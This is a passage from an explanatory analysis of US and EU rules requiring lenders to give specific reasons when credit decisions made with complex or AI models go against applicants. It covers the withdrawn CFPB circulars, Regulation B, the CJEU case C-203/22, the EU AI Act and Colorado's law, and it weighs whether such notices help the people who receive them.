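The CFPB issued two circulars about giving reasons for decisions made with complex models, and later withdrew both. In the first, Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. It also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. Babic and Cohen similarly complain that such explanations describe a different model from the one that made the decision.

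In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB says lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons on the official sample forms when those reasons are inaccurate or not specific enough. The law firm Venable (2023) quotes one of the circular's examples, taken from Regulation B. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's broader "insufficient credit references".

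The circular went further for unusual data, such as records of where people shop. Another law firm, Skadden (2024), said this seemed to set a higher standard than the forms, which list no reason as specific as "the location of the business". Skadden has a point about the forms, but they date from a time when lenders used a handful of familiar factors. A reason as general as "purchasing history" would give an applicant very little to correct or change.

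CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with the circular that had set up the series. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Advocacy's summary, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), reports that the bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final and its review would continue. CFPB's *Recent updates* lists no replacement for either circular, though that page may not cover every kind of document.

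The withdrawal did not change lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the act and Regulation B. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The official commentary on the act and regulation is still in force. It also has legal weight that the circulars never had, because ECOA protects a lender from civil liability if it follows the commentary in good faith. Lenders did lose a clear signal of how the CFPB would apply old rules to new models.

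The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but on other matters. The summary of the final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, mentions disparate impact (the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not mention notices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says that the rule took effect on 21 July and removed all references to disparate impact. It adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

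Krishnan suggests that lenders should look for discrimination in the pattern of outcomes instead of explaining each decision, as do Babic and colleagues. Lenders can still do so, but the regulator that wrote the rule no longer treats such a pattern as a violation of ECOA in itself.

In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to consider, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that a person refused because of their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. An accurate notice could say "rental history" in either case, but the applicant could not tell from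 those words whether the record was acting as a proxy for race, and a range check could not show this either.

Better Markets (2026), the group that later criticised the OCC's framework, told members of Congress in August that a model is not ready for use if the lender can't explain why an applicant was refused. This describes the law correctly if "explain" means giving accurate principal reasons, but overstates what the law requires if it means giving a full explanation. A lender may use a model that nobody fully understands, provided it can show that the reasons it gives applicants are the real ones.

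### Europe and Colorado

The explanation owed under European law is closer to a counterfactual. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The case, C-203/22, went to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 on the General Data Protection Regulation's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

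The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the agency considered part of the answer a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

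For A, the US notice could give "card utilisation" as a reason. An answer like the one the court suggested would add that average utilisation would have been enough for approval. The lender can calculate this from the contributions its check already uses, at least on a scorecard. The court's rejection of raw formulas also shows that the fullest account isn't always the most useful, since a list of several hundred model weights wouldn't help A understand the refusal.

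The EU AI Act treats the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use and provides for monitoring and explanation by giving different people different powers. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, as well as interpret its output correctly and override it. Range and contribution checks would help with the monitoring. Article 86 covers people affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements.

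Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign off on the score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful when a person was involved in the decision and the data protection rule on automated decisions might not apply.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027, which gives lenders more time to prepare. It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

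In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI decisions. Under the law as passed, a company that used AI in an adverse decision about, for example, credit or housing would have had to state the principal reasons, how much the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. People could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where feasible. The legislature has since amended the law, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. The 2024 version would have been especially useful to someone like C, because it combined the reason with a way to correct the file and get a new decision.

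### Do notices help the people who receive them?

A critic of notices can say that lenders meet the law with phrases that few people understand and fewer act on. If so, the duty to give reasons adds cost to every refusal, and lenders might prevent more wrong decisions by spending that money on audits and better checks.

The best evidence on corrections is about credit reports rather than notices. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might have mattered, and 21% got something changed after disputing it. The credit score changed for 13% of participants, and about 5% had a large enough increase to move into a better risk category. Not all of the participants had been refused credit, and errors may well be more common among people who have been.

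The results show that many people can find errors and get them fixed when someone helps them read the file. Most refused applicants have no such help. They also have to persuade the bureau to correct the file, and the CFPB found that Equifax usually accepted the data supplier's answer without reviewing the dispute itself.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how many people understand the notices or get a refusal reversed because of one, but losses at each stage multiply. Suppose 1,000 refusals in a year depend on a false entry like C's, and the checks flag none of them. If 30% of these people order their credit report, 80% of those find the entry and 60% of those get it removed, the notices lead to 144 corrections. Most of the errors would remain, but an audit of a random 5% of the same refusals would correct only 50, even if it caught every error it looked at.

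The critic has a stronger case about the wording. C's notice can say "late payments" without identifying the payment, so C must order a report, read every account and recognise the one that belongs to somebody else. A notice that named the account and the month would make that much easier. If it doubled the share of people who checked, from 30% to 60%, the number of corrections would also double, to 288.

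Reasons can also be useful to the lender, which has to work them out for every refusal and can count them. Suppose inquiries are the first reason on 30% of 2,000 notices one month and 20% of 2,000 the next. Chance alone would rarely change the share by more than three percentage points, so the applicants, the data or the software must have changed. Equifax's frozen date, which affected the count of recent inquiries, is a fault that might show up this way. Counting the reasons would give an engineer a good place to start looking for the cause, though it wouldn't identify it.

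Even so, the notice is of little use to A if A can't tell what to change. The commentary sets a minimum, and a lender can write more. The lender could tell A that the application was 10 points short, that average card utilisation would have added 35 points, and that the scorecard may have changed by the time A applies again. On a scorecard, the software that runs the contribution check has already calculated both figures.
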